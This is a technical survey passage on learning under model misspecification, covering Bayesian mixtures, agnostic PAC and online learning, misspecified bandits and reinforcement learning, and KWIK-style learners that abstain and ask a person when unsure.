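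In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list other problems. Tempering doesn't help if the prior gives too little weight to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, or if the KL-closest hypothesis is wrong for the task. In linear regression, for example, that hypothesis minimises squared error, which suits predicting the mean of Y, but a user who cares about absolute error needs the median. Replacing the likelihood with one built from the user's own loss function solves this for a single task, but they did not know how to handle several unrelated tasks at once. The 2012 convergence theorem for SafeBayes requires a fixed limit on the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities for the same outcome, a requirement the regression model violates. The choice of η also depends on the order of the data.

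### What survives, and how little it says about decisions

The agnostic guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture holds for every Bayesian mixture, because the dominance inequality is still true when any hypothesis h in the class takes the place of the truth. If h has prior weight w, taking logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w), for every sequence x.

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x. The bound holds even if the data are dependent or an adversary picks them. In both coin examples w is 1/2, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 0.69 nats, however many tosses there are.

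How much that comparison guarantees depends on how well the best hypothesis in the class predicts. Suppose the coin is fair and the two candidates put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.8. Over 1,000 tosses, the better candidate's log loss is about 87 nats higher than that of a fair-coin forecast, and the learner does no better. It values a ticket that pays $1 on tails at about 70 cents, when the ticket is worth 50.

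The bound also doesn't cover credible sets, which are sets of hypotheses that together have, say, 95% of the posterior weight. If every hypothesis is false, no credible set can contain the truth, and a credible set may not even contain the right value of a single quantity. Suppose a learner considers every possible bias of a coin and assumes that tosses are independent, but a faulty recorder enters each toss twice. The learner still converges to the right bias. But because it treats the duplicates as new evidence, its 95% intervals contain the right bias only about 83% of the time, even with plenty of data. If the recorder enters each toss ten times, this falls to 46%.

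A Bayesian learner's confidence does not protect it when every hypothesis is false. Zaffora Blando (2024) explains in *Pride and Probability* that a Bayesian is certain in advance that its beliefs will converge to the truth, but this certainty is relative to its own prior.

Low log loss doesn't guarantee few mistakes either. In an earlier conference version of their paper, Grünwald and Langford work out what the bound implies for a yes/no classifier. When the mixture makes a mistake, it has given the right label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the total log loss in bits. If the best classifier errs 20% of the time, this only limits the learner's long-run error rate to 72%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

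Another of their examples has three features, each with its own classifier. On every example, one randomly chosen feature is right, and the other two are both set by a single coin toss. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time. If the class also contains all mixtures of the three, the KL-closest hypothesis is their equal average, with no added noise. The average is right whenever all three features agree. When they disagree, the odd one out is always right, but the average gives its label a probability of only 1/3. The average has a log loss of 0.55 nats per example, compared with 0.64 for the best single classifier, but it picks the wrong label half the time, compared with a third for each single classifier.

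The KL-closest hypothesis can also lead to a worse decision than one the learner has rejected. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of failing on each run, and the learner's only candidates are 3% and 25%. Their KL divergences from the true distribution are 0.053 and 0.072 nats, so the posterior settles on 3%. If the rule is to stop the machine when the estimated risk is above 5%, the learner keeps it running, although it would have stopped the machine under the 25% hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and no theory in the class is true, the posterior in their setting also settles on the theories with the smallest KL divergence, and such theories can understate harm in the same way.

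## What can be guaranteed without the assumption?

A Bayesian mixture's log loss is never much higher than that of the best hypothesis in its class, but this only weakly limits its mistakes. Agnostic learning directly compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie chose the name in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994) because the designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. They adapted a model that David Haussler published in 1992.

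An agnostic learner sees random examples and must return a rule whose error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most ε above that of the best rule in a comparison class. The definition assumes nothing about where the labels come from, though the examples must still be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Kearns and colleagues point out that when the truth is too complex for the class, even the best approximation "may incur significant error".

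### The price in examples

For a finite class of |H| rules, Krishnamurthy proves that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough without the assumption. For the earlier class of 2^20 rules, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 383,000 examples, compared with 1,847 when the class contains the true rule. The guarantee is also weaker. Instead of being at most 1%, the learner's error rate is at most one percentage point above that of the best rule in the class, whose own error rate could be anything.

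The learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule's observed error rate on n examples differs from its true error rate by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Summing this bound over all the rules, with t = ε/2, shows that with probability 1 − δ every observed rate is within ε/2 of the true one. The chosen rule's true rate is then at most ε/2 above its observed rate, and the best rule's observed rate is at most ε/2 above its true rate. Since the chosen rule has the lowest observed rate, its true rate is at most ε above the best rule's.

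The bound has 1/ε² in place of 1/ε because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. If the class contains the truth, the learner can discard any rule that errs once, and a rule with a 1% error rate has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of making no mistakes on 1,847 examples. If every rule errs, the learner may have to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 21%, which requires averaging over many examples.

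Without realizability, a learner needs less extra data when some rule in the class is nearly correct. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies how the learner's excess error depends on τ, the error rate of the best rule in the class. For a given class, the excess error shrinks roughly like √(τ/n) plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. When τ is close to zero, the learner in this setting therefore needs hardly more data than in the realizable case.

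A designer could also lower τ by enlarging the class. Squaring the number of rules, from 2^20 to 2^40, only raises the requirement from 383,000 examples to 660,000. But the designer can't keep enlarging the class until it includes every possible rule. Krishnamurthy proves that for any learner that sees at most half as many examples as there are possible cases, there is a perfectly solvable problem on which it has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more.

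These bounds apply to the number of examples needed, not to computing time. Kearns and colleagues show that learning a class agnostically is at least as hard as learning it when an adversary has tampered with some of the examples. They give evidence that agnostic learning is intractable even for simple conjunctions, such as "unsafe if the valve is open and the pump is off". Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that many natural problems are easy in the realizable case but intractable in the agnostic one.

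### Learning one case at a time

In online learning, cases arrive one by one, and an adversary may choose them. The learner predicts each label before seeing the right answer. If the class contains the true rule, the learner can keep a version space (the set of rules that agree with all the data so far) and predict by majority vote among those rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the version space, so with 2^20 rules the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs.

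In 1988, Nick Littlestone found the exact limit on a deterministic learner's mistakes. It is the Littlestone dimension, the depth of the deepest full tree of yes/no questions in which every possible series of answers agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can walk down the tree and declare every prediction wrong, which forces any deterministic learner to make that many mistakes. Littlestone's algorithm never makes more. Some infinite classes have a finite Littlestone dimension.

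Without realizability, no finite limit on mistakes exists. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) instead proves a limit on regret, the expected number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. For a finite class H, regret over T rounds is at most √(½ · ln|H| · T). With 2^20 rules, that limit is 263 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 2,633 in a million, so the rate falls from 2.6% to 0.26% as the total grows. No algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times √(d · T), where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

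The proof assumes that the learner randomises its predictions and that each label is fixed before the prediction is revealed. Even the agnostic guarantee therefore does not cover worlds where the label always contradicts the prediction. Thomas Cover noted in 1965 that regret in such a world grows in proportion to time, even if the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", because the learner is wrong every time and one of those two hypotheses is right at least half the time.

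Ben-David and colleagues also cover cases between the two extremes. If the best rule makes at most 100 mistakes, a learner with 2^20 rules can keep its expected number of mistakes below 167. If the labels come from a rule in the class but random noise flips up to a quarter of them, the learner's predictions disagree with that rule only about 103 times in expectation, however long it runs. The limit is absolute again because, apart from the noise, the class contains the true rule.

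### Why a relative guarantee is not a safety guarantee

Suppose one proposed action in a thousand is dangerous, and the class contains two rules. The first labels everything safe, so its error rate is 0.1%. The second catches every dangerous action but also blocks 2% of the safe ones, so its error rate is about 2%. An agnostic learner chooses the first rule and lets every dangerous action through. This choice satisfies the learner's guarantee, and more data would make the learner more likely to choose the first rule.

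The obvious fix is to assign a larger loss to the worse mistake. If a missed danger counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the first rule has an average loss of 1 per action and the second only 0.02, so the learner picks the second. This works when the designer can quantify the harm in advance and the class contains a cautious enough rule. If the best rule in the class still misses one danger in twenty, the learner will too. Letting the learner abstain does not solve this, because agnostic KWIK learning also allows errors that depend on how wrong the best hypothesis is.

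It takes a lot of data to show that disasters are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule permits fewer than one disaster per million actions takes about three million random examples, even if none of them contains a disaster. The examples also have to come from the same distribution as the cases the system will face later, which is hard to arrange when the system's own actions determine what it sees next.

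Another weakness of online regret is that it scores the best rule only on the cases that actually occurred. Suppose a controller destroys a power plant on its first day and every rule scores zero from then on. The controller's regret for all later days is zero, because no rule could have done better in the ruined plant, so its total regret is at most one day's worth. A trap, meaning a mistake from which no later action can recover, therefore adds little to regret. A more useful measure would compare the controller's results with what would have happened if another policy had been in charge from the start, but that is much harder to learn.

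### Acting on a slightly wrong model

A labelled example can be used to score every rule in the class, but a learner that acts sees only the result of the action it took. The simplest problem of this kind is a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward.

According to Kosoy and Pathak, an agnostic bandit learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of policies it competes with, rather than the square root of its logarithm. Ignoring constants, a learner competing with a million policies needs about ten billion rounds to bring its average regret down to 1%. With full feedback, the online bound above guarantees the same average regret after about 69,000 rounds.

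A good model should help the learner by letting it infer the rewards of untried actions from those it has tried, but these inferences can be fragile. Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting*, prove that for some classes a learner can find the best of n actions in a constant number of tries if it assumes realizability, but needs almost n tries, up to a logarithmic factor, if it must allow for just one action that doesn't fit the class.

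Suppose one of 1,000 actions has a reward that encodes which of the others is best. A learner that assumes its hypothesis class contains the true environment can try that action, switch to the one it identifies, and stop exploring. A learner that allows for some action having a higher reward than every hypothesis predicts has to try nearly all of them, because any of them could be that action. It has to do this even when the encoded answer is correct.

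One misfit can be arbitrarily large, so a model that is slightly wrong everywhere may be a fairer test. In a misspecified linear bandit, each action has d known numbers, called features, and one set of weights on those features predicts every action's reward to within ε. If ε is zero and rewards have no noise, the learner can work out the weights by trying d well-chosen actions.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show how badly this can fail when ε is not zero. In their example, an agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and exactly one final position gives a reward of 1, while the rest give 0. Each position's features form a random vector of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the winning position's features serve as the weights,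 the prediction is 1 for that position and close to 0 for every other. But an equally good set of weights would exist whichever position was the winner, so the agent cannot tell from the features which one it is.

The agent therefore has to search through exponentially many positions, even if it knows in advance where every choice leads. Du and colleagues add that almost any random choice of features makes the example hard. However, the example places the reward at only one of those positions, and they suggest that further assumptions about rewards could be crucial.

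*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) applies the argument to bandits, where it is easy to quantify. With a million actions and 11,053 features, a linear model can match every reward to within 0.1, and the learner may still need about 500,000 tries on average to find the only action that gives a reward.

They also prove that, for any set of features, a learner can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best after roughly 4d · log log d + 16 tries, however many actions there are. The learner chooses which actions to try using a result from the theory of experimental design, so that the model's errors on those actions grow by a factor of at most √(2d) when the learner extrapolates to the rest. With 10 features (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, fewer than 100 tries are enough to find an action within 0.11 of the best, even among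 a million.

The two results are consistent because they concern different amounts of error. For some sets of 1,000 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best takes at least 18 trillion tries. With the same number of features, a learner that accepts a shortfall of about 91ε needs roughly 10,000. In the example with a million actions, the positive result still holds but is useless, because it allows an error of about 30 when no reward is above 1.

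When rewards are noisy and the learner plays for n rounds, Lattimore and colleagues bound its regret by a constant times

√(d · n · log(nk)) + ε · n · √d · log n,

where k is the number of actions. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and its average per round shrinks to zero. The second is the cost of the wrong model, and it grows at least in proportion to time. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, it comes to at least 0.1 per round, ten times the model's own error, before the logarithm and the constant.

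Supervised learning has no such multiplier. When cases are drawn at random rather than chosen by the learner, the average squared error is about d/n + ε², and the number of features, d, doesn't affect the misspecification term, ε². This is because a supervised learner is evaluated on its average error, while a learner that acts picks the action with the highest prediction, which is often one whose value the model overestimates.

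Errors compound over many steps. For an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where d is the number of features and ε is the model's largest error in predicting any policy's value. They believe the 1/(1 − γ)² factor can't be improved. If γ is 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 100. With 100 features and an ε of 0.001, the bound is also 100 or more, so it guarantees nothing.

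A learner also can't determine how good its result is without a bound ε on the model's error. Lattimore and colleagues' bandit algorithm runs without ε as an input, but its guarantee depends on ε. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms* reaches a more negative conclusion for learners that must certify which actions are good.

In a 2025 paper on misspecified linear bandits, a learner with no upper bound on its model's error is effectively no better off than one without a model.

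Changing the objective can reduce the regret that model error adds. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies bandits whose objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In this setting, a model error of ζ adds regret of order ζ² per round. With ζ = 0.01, that is about 1 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 if the added regret were proportional to ζ. The algorithm has to know ζ, and regret is measured against the best policy under the penalized objective, which may not be the policy that earns the most reward.

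### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to a series of steps, in which each action also affects the situations that follow. An agnostic learner is given a class of policies and must find one that does almost as well as the best of them, even if the optimal policy is not in the class. Each policy's performance is measured from the start, so the comparison includes any reward lost by falling into a trap.

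In general, a reinforcement learner can do little better than try the policies one by one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes a lower bound on the number of samples that is proportional to the smallest of three numbers: the possible action sequences, the policies in the class, and the state-action pairs. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million possible action sequences, even if the set of states is very large. In supervised learning, the number of samples needed would grow only with the logarithm of the size of the class.

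Some policy classes are much easier to learn than their size suggests. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) measures this with the spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in a class could reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. For example, a class might have one policy for each state, which goes right in that state and left everywhere else. The class may be infinite, but over 20 steps its policies can reach at most 21 pairs at any one step. For a class that contains every fixed sequence of 20 lefts and rights, the number is about a million.

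Li's thesis works out what a learner can achieve with different kinds of access to the environment.

| What the learner can do | What is known for agnostic learning |
|---|---|
| Run policies from the start | A small spanning capacity is not enough. It suffices if, in addition, a few core policies cover most of what the others do (the "sunflower property") |
| Set a simulator to any state | A small spanning capacity is both necessary and sufficient |
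| Restart from random states that cover the environment well | The number of episodes can still grow exponentially with the number of steps |
| Restart from such states and also return to any state already seen | Efficient learning is possible if a few hidden states generate everything the learner observes |

Access to an expert who can give the value of any action helps a great deal if the expert's policy is in the class, but in the worst case the benefit disappears if it isn't.

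Du and colleagues show that an agent can need exponentially many episodes even when the class contains the optimal policy and a linear rule represents that policy perfectly, with a clear margin. The thesis left open whether random restarts would change this.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) settled the question with results obtained using GPT 5.6 Pro. Some problems require exponentially many episodes even when the class contains the optimal policy and no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the restarts do. Under a stronger condition, which limits how much more likely any single action can make a state than the restarts do, the exponent grows with the square root of the number of steps. This improves on the agnostic case, but for 100 steps, two actions and a limit of four, the upper bound still contains a factor of about 10^18.

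The classical algorithms for this setting avoid the exponential complexity by assuming policy completeness. Roughly, this means that improving any policy in the class produces another policy in the class. Algorithms that estimate the value of actions often rely on a similar condition, Bellman completeness, which requires that one step of backward planning from any function in the class produces another function in the class. Both conditions are stronger than realizability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Bellman completeness can rarely be verified in advance.

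*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) shows that three practical kinds of algorithm learn efficiently even when the optimal policy is outside the policy class. The class must be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, and it must satisfy "variational gradient dominance". Roughly, this means that if no small change within the class can improve a policy, that policy must be close to the best in the class. This condition is strictly weaker than the standard completeness assumptions, but it still assumes something about how the class and the environment fit together.

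### Learning a model of the system

Engineers often fit a model of a machine first and then compute a policy from the model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask what this achieves when no model in the class is exact. They compare the learned policy with any other policy and show that its extra cost is at most

planning error + ½(c₁ + c₂) · S · model error.

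The model error is the model's average prediction error on the training data. The mismatch coefficient c₁ is the largest ratio, over all situations, between how often the learned policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the training data. The coefficient c₂ is the same ratio for the rival policy. S depends on the range of costs and on how far ahead the agent looks.

For costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, S is 90 and the total cost can't exceed 10. With a model error of 0.01, perfect planning and no mismatch, the bound on the extra cost is 0.9. If the learned policy visits some situation 100 times as often as the training data did, the bound rises to 45, which is more than the maximum total cost. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, so on some systems the extra cost is as large as the formula allows. In their helicopter example, a model trained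 on flights near the desired path can produce a controller that leaves that path and enters regions where the model is inaccurate.

One remedy is to refit the model repeatedly. In each round, the learner computes a policy from its current model, runs it on the real system, adds the new data to data from a fixed exploration distribution, and fits the model again. Any online algorithm whose average regret goes to zero can do the fitting. The final policy then does nearly as well as any other policy whose behaviour the exploration data cover, provided that some model in the class predicts all the collected data well.

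Ross and Bagnell demonstrated the method on aerobatic manoeuvres with a simulated helicopter, where a crash does no damage. With a real helicopter, the learner would detect that its model is wrong in some region by flying there under a policy computed from that model.

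## Can a learner that says "I don't know" be trusted when its class is wrong?

A real helicopter can't be allowed to crash each time its controller needs to find out where the model is wrong, so a safer design would have the learner stop and ask a person whenever it is unsure. Most guarantees about this kind of abstention use the version space again, but the learner needs unanimity instead of a majority. It predicts a label for a new case only if all the rules that fit the labels so far agree on it, and otherwise it abstains.

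Under realizability and with error-free labels, this learner never makes a mistake. The true rule agrees with every label, so it stays in the version space. When all the rules in the version space agree on a case, they therefore agree with the true rule.

The argument works for any number of examples, even if an adversary chooses the cases. But if the class doesn't contain the true rule, unanimity only means that no rule in the class both fits the data and gives the case a different label.

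### A unanimous mistake

Suppose a furnace is safe only at settings from 0.3 to 0.6 on a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The learner's class contains only thresholds, which are rules of the form "safe at t and above, unsafe below t". Engineers have tested six settings, all below 0.6, and found the furnace unsafe at 0.05, 0.12 and 0.28, and safe at 0.31, 0.44 and 0.58.

The thresholds that fit these results lie between 0.28 and 0.31. The learner abstains on settings in that gap and answers everywhere else. At 0.9, all of these thresholds give the label "safe", so the learner wrongly predicts "safe". A thousand more tests spread over the range below 0.6 would shrink the gap to about 0.001 but wouldn't change the answer at 0.9.

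A single test at 0.8 would reveal the problem. The furnace is unsafe there, which requires a threshold above 0.8, while the safe result at 0.31 requires a threshold of 0.31 or less. No threshold fits both, so the version space is empty. If the labels are correct, an empty version space proves that the truth is outside the class. The learner also has no rules left to consult, so the designer has to decide beforehand what it should do in that case. The cautious choice is to abstain on everything.

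A larger class would have avoided the mistake without the extra test. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "safe between a and b". The six original results are consistent with any b from 0.58 to 1, so some of the remaining rules label 0.9 safe and others label it unsafe, and the learner abstains. Disagreement among the remaining rules shows what the data haven't settled within the class, but it doesn't measure how far the whole class is from the truth.

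### Random examples

Selective classification applies the same idea to a learner that trains once on random labelled examples and then answers or declines new cases from the same distribution. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener proposed a rule of this kind in 2010. The rule guarantees zero error in the realizable case, as Zhang and Chaudhuri explain in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016).

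The amount of data then affects only how often the learner abstains. For a threshold class that contains the truth, n examples spread evenly over the range leave an average gap of about 2/(n + 1) between the nearest examples on either side of the true threshold. After 100 examples, the learner abstains on about 2% of new cases and is right on all the others.

El-Yaniv and Wiener extended the idea to misspecified classes in 2011. When every rule in the class makes some mistakes, the version space soon becomes empty, so the learner needs a more tolerant shortlist. It can keep every rule whose observed error rate is close to the lowest. With enough examples, Hoeffding's inequality ensures that the best rule in the class is very probably on the shortlist. If the learner answers only when the whole shortlist agrees, each of its answers then matches the best rule's. Zhang and Chaudhuri describe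 this guarantee as zero error with respect to the optimal hypothesis.

The learner still makes the best rule's mistakes wherever it doesn't abstain. Suppose the furnace learner now gets data from the whole dial, with 95% of settings spread evenly below 0.6 and 5% above. The best threshold is 0.3, which is wrong only on the settings above 0.6. If the shortlist includes every threshold with an error rate within two percentage points of the best, it runs from about 0.287 to 0.313. The learner abstains in that range and labels every setting above 0.6 "safe", even though its training data include many examples of unsafe settings there.

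Matching the best rule in the class is a sensible goal when that rule errs because of random noise in the labels, which no rule could predict. In the furnace example, the guarantee is the same even though the errors are systematic and another class would avoid them.

Conformal prediction, another approach that Zhang and Chaudhuri mention, produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" amounts to an abstention. The method doesn't require a hypothesis class to contain the truth, but the standard version requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The probability is also an average over all cases, so the furnace system could be wrong on every setting above 0.6 and still meet a 95% guarantee, because only 5% of settings are above 0.6.

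### "Knows what it knows"

Random examples are a poor model for an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced KWIK learning for such agents. An adversary picks a true function from the class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or abstains, under three conditions:

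- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run must be within ε of the right output.
- The number of abstentions must stay below a limit B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts.
- The learner sees the right output, or a noisy version of it, only when it abstains.

For a finite class and noiseless labels, the version-space rule meets this definition with at most |H| − 1 abstentions. The learner abstains only if two remaining rules disagree, and the label it then receives eliminates at least one of them. The true rule always remains, so the learner can eliminate at most |H| − 1 rules.

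Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees which patrons have come and must predict whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to abstain about a million times.

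Noise adds to the number of abstentions. To learn a coin's probability of heads to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner can abstain on the first ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses and then use the observed frequency. With ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 26,500 tosses. The learner then predicts forever and sees no further tosses, so if the coin's bias later changes, which the class doesn't allow for, it can't detect the change.

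The definition of KWIK learning explicitly assumes realizability. Li and colleagues add that the limit on abstentions should hold even if the true function is outside the class, although the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A learner with 380 hypotheses therefore abstains at most 379 times whether or not any hypothesis is true, but its predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if one is. For safety, one would want the predictions to stay accurate even if the learner had to abstain more often.

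Suppose the bar has two instigators, Ann and Bob. One evening Ann is there alone. Some hypotheses predict a fight and others don't, so the learner abstains and then sees a fight. Only the hypotheses in which Ann is the instigator remain. When Bob comes alone, they all predict a quiet evening, and the learner does too. It doesn't see the outcome, because it didn't abstain, so it will make the same mistake every time Bob comes alone.

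The version-space algorithm detects misspecification when its version space becomes empty, since this means that the true function is outside the class. With yes/no labels, this can never happen. The learner sees a label only if its remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them predicted that label and survives. With more than two possible outputs, the version space can become empty, because the correct output may match none of the predictions.

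The order of the cases also determines which mistakes become permanent. If the furnace learner's first case is 0.45, it abstains, receives the label "safe" and eliminates all thresholds above 0.45, so it then labels every higher setting safe. If its first case is 0.9, it receives the label "unsafe" and keeps only thresholds above 0.9, so it labels every lower setting unsafe, including those from 0.3 to 0.6.

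Random audits would help, but if a person checks 1% of the learner's answers, a recurring mistake will go unnoticed about 100 times on average before an audit catches it. This is tolerable for frequent and minor mistakes but not for rare and catastrophic ones. With audits, there is also no longer a fixed limit on the number of times the system needs a person.

### Asking about human judgements

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as a research problem. The aim is for a system to recognise when its training data don't determine the right label, and to ask a person about those cases. KWIK learning is a formal version of this problem.

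The Alignment Forum essay *reliable prediction* compares KWIK with active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. An active learner that looks for the most ambiguous question may ask a person "weird" questions instead of informative ones. A KWIK learner asks only about cases that come up, but it still needs a good hypothesis about how the person would answer. It detects ambiguity, which means disagreement among the hypotheses that fit its data. The furnace learner misses its mistake at 0.9 because every threshold that fits its data gives the same label there.

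### Adding more classes

A designer who is unsure which class is right can use several. Li and colleagues describe a "union" algorithm that runs a KWIK learner for each class and abstains if any learner abstains or if their predictions differ. When it sees the correct output, it removes every learner that predicted something else.

In one example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from the input to an unknown point, and the other assumes that it is a straight-line function of the input. The first two observations are that input 2 gives output 2 and input 8 gives output 4. Each learner can fit these observations in exactly one way. For input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the union algorithm abstains. It then observes that the output is 3 and uses the distance learner from then on. A system with only the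 line learner would have answered 5/3 without abstaining.

Combining learners adds few abstentions when labels have no noise. The combined algorithm abstains at most as many times as all its learners together, plus once for each learner it removes because of a disagreement. It can therefore cover many classes, but at least one of them must contain the truth. If all the learners are wrong in the same way about a case, the algorithm gives the same wrong answer.

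### When "I don't know" means "go and look"

Li and colleagues developed KWIK learning mainly for exploration. In one example, an agent repeatedly walks through a network from a start to a goal. The cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. On its first trip, the agent takes the shortest path and learns that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

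Ordinary regression could now return weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these costs but are wrong. With those weights, the path the agent has already taken looks cheapest, so the agent keeps taking it and never finds the better one. A KWIK learner identifies which costs the data determine. Subtracting the two observations shows that an edge with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The data don't determine the cost of an edge with features (0, 0, 1), so the agent assumes for now that it costs 0. The agent therefore tries the path with that edge, and that path is the cheapest. With three features, the agent takes a path that isn't the cheapest at most three times.

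The same method works for much more complicated environments. According to *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012), any KWIK learner for a model of the environment can be turned into a reinforcement-learning agent that seeks out situations where the learner abstains. With high probability, the number of suboptimal actions the agent takes is at most polynomial in the model's parameters.

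That bound counts suboptimal actions but not how bad each one is, and even one can be a trap. An agent that assumes the best about anything unknown will also seek out the situations where a cautious system would ask for help. To be safe, a learner that abstains has to pass the decision to someone who already knows what to do, as an imitator does when it asks its demonstrator.

A wrong class can also make the agent explore too little. If costs are not a weighted sum of the features, the edge with features (0, 1, 1) might cost 0. The agent would still be certain that it costs 2 and might never cross it.

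### Approximately right classes

Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed this case by allowing the class to have some approximation error. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

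A finite class with numerical outputs shows the effect of the approximation error. Suppose some hypothesis is within D of the truth on every input, and the learner is given D. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose predictions are within D of every observed output. On a new input, if the lowest and highest predictions of the remaining hypotheses are at most 2D apart, the learner predicts their midpoint. Otherwise, it abstains.

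The best hypothesis always survives, so its prediction lies between the lowest and the highest and is within D of the midpoint. The right output is within D of that prediction, so the learner's error is at most 2D. When the learner abstains, the lowest and highest predictions are more than 2D apart, so they can't both be within D of the right output. Each abstention therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the limit of |H| − 1 still holds.

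The designer has to give the learner D for this to work. If the true approximation error is 0.05 but the designer sets D to 0.01, the learner may discard the best hypothesis after its first question, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the designer sets D to 0.5 to be safe, the guarantee allows an error of 1. D also has to cover every input the system will meet, including inputs nobody has data on.

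These errors add up when an agent plans ahead. With D = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, reward predictions that are off by 2D can make the estimate of a policy's total value off by 2. That can make a bad policy look better than a good one if their true values differ by less than 2.

With an infinite class, a learner can need to abstain many more times when the class is only approximately right. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and the class contains the straight lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1. If the truth is one of these lines, the learner abstains at most once, because the right output at any input above 0 determines the slope.

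Now suppose the truth only stays within D = 0.01 of some line, and the learner's predictions may be off by at most 0.03. If the correct output at input x is 0, the slope can be anything between −0.01/x and 0.01/x. The range of possible outputs widens with distance from the origin, and beyond 2x no prediction is guaranteed to be within 0.03 of the truth. An adversary can force six abstentions by showing the inputs 0.021, 0.043, 0.087, 0.175, 0.351 and 0.703, with an output of 0 each time. If D is 0.0001 and the permitted error is 0.0003, the adversary can force 13. The better approximation leads to more abstentions here because the permitted error is also smaller, but if the approximation is perfect, the learner needs to abstain only once.

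### Allowing a few mistakes

A maximum error of D doesn't help with yes/no labels, where a prediction is either right or completely wrong. For these labels, one can instead allow the learner a limited number of mistakes. This helps a great deal even under realizability, because a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask far too often.

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes a class in which each rule labels exactly one input positive. If there are 2^20 inputs, each negative label eliminates only one rule, so a learner that must never make a mistake may have to abstain as many as 1,048,575 times. A learner that guesses "negative" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake.

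Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied the cases between these extremes. For a finite class H that contains the truth, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. With one mistake allowed, the limit for a class of about a million rules falls to 2,048 abstentions.

The learner achieves this by predicting only when a large majority of its remaining rules agree. In this setting, unlike in KWIK learning, it sees the right label after every case. Suppose it starts with 2^20 rules and may make one mistake. If at most 1,024 rules disagree with the majority about a case, it predicts the majority's label. Otherwise it abstains, and the right label eliminates more than 1,024 rules, so it can abstain at most 1,024 times before its mistake. If it makes the mistake, only the minority's rules remain, at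 most 1,024 of them, and from then on it answers only when they all agree.

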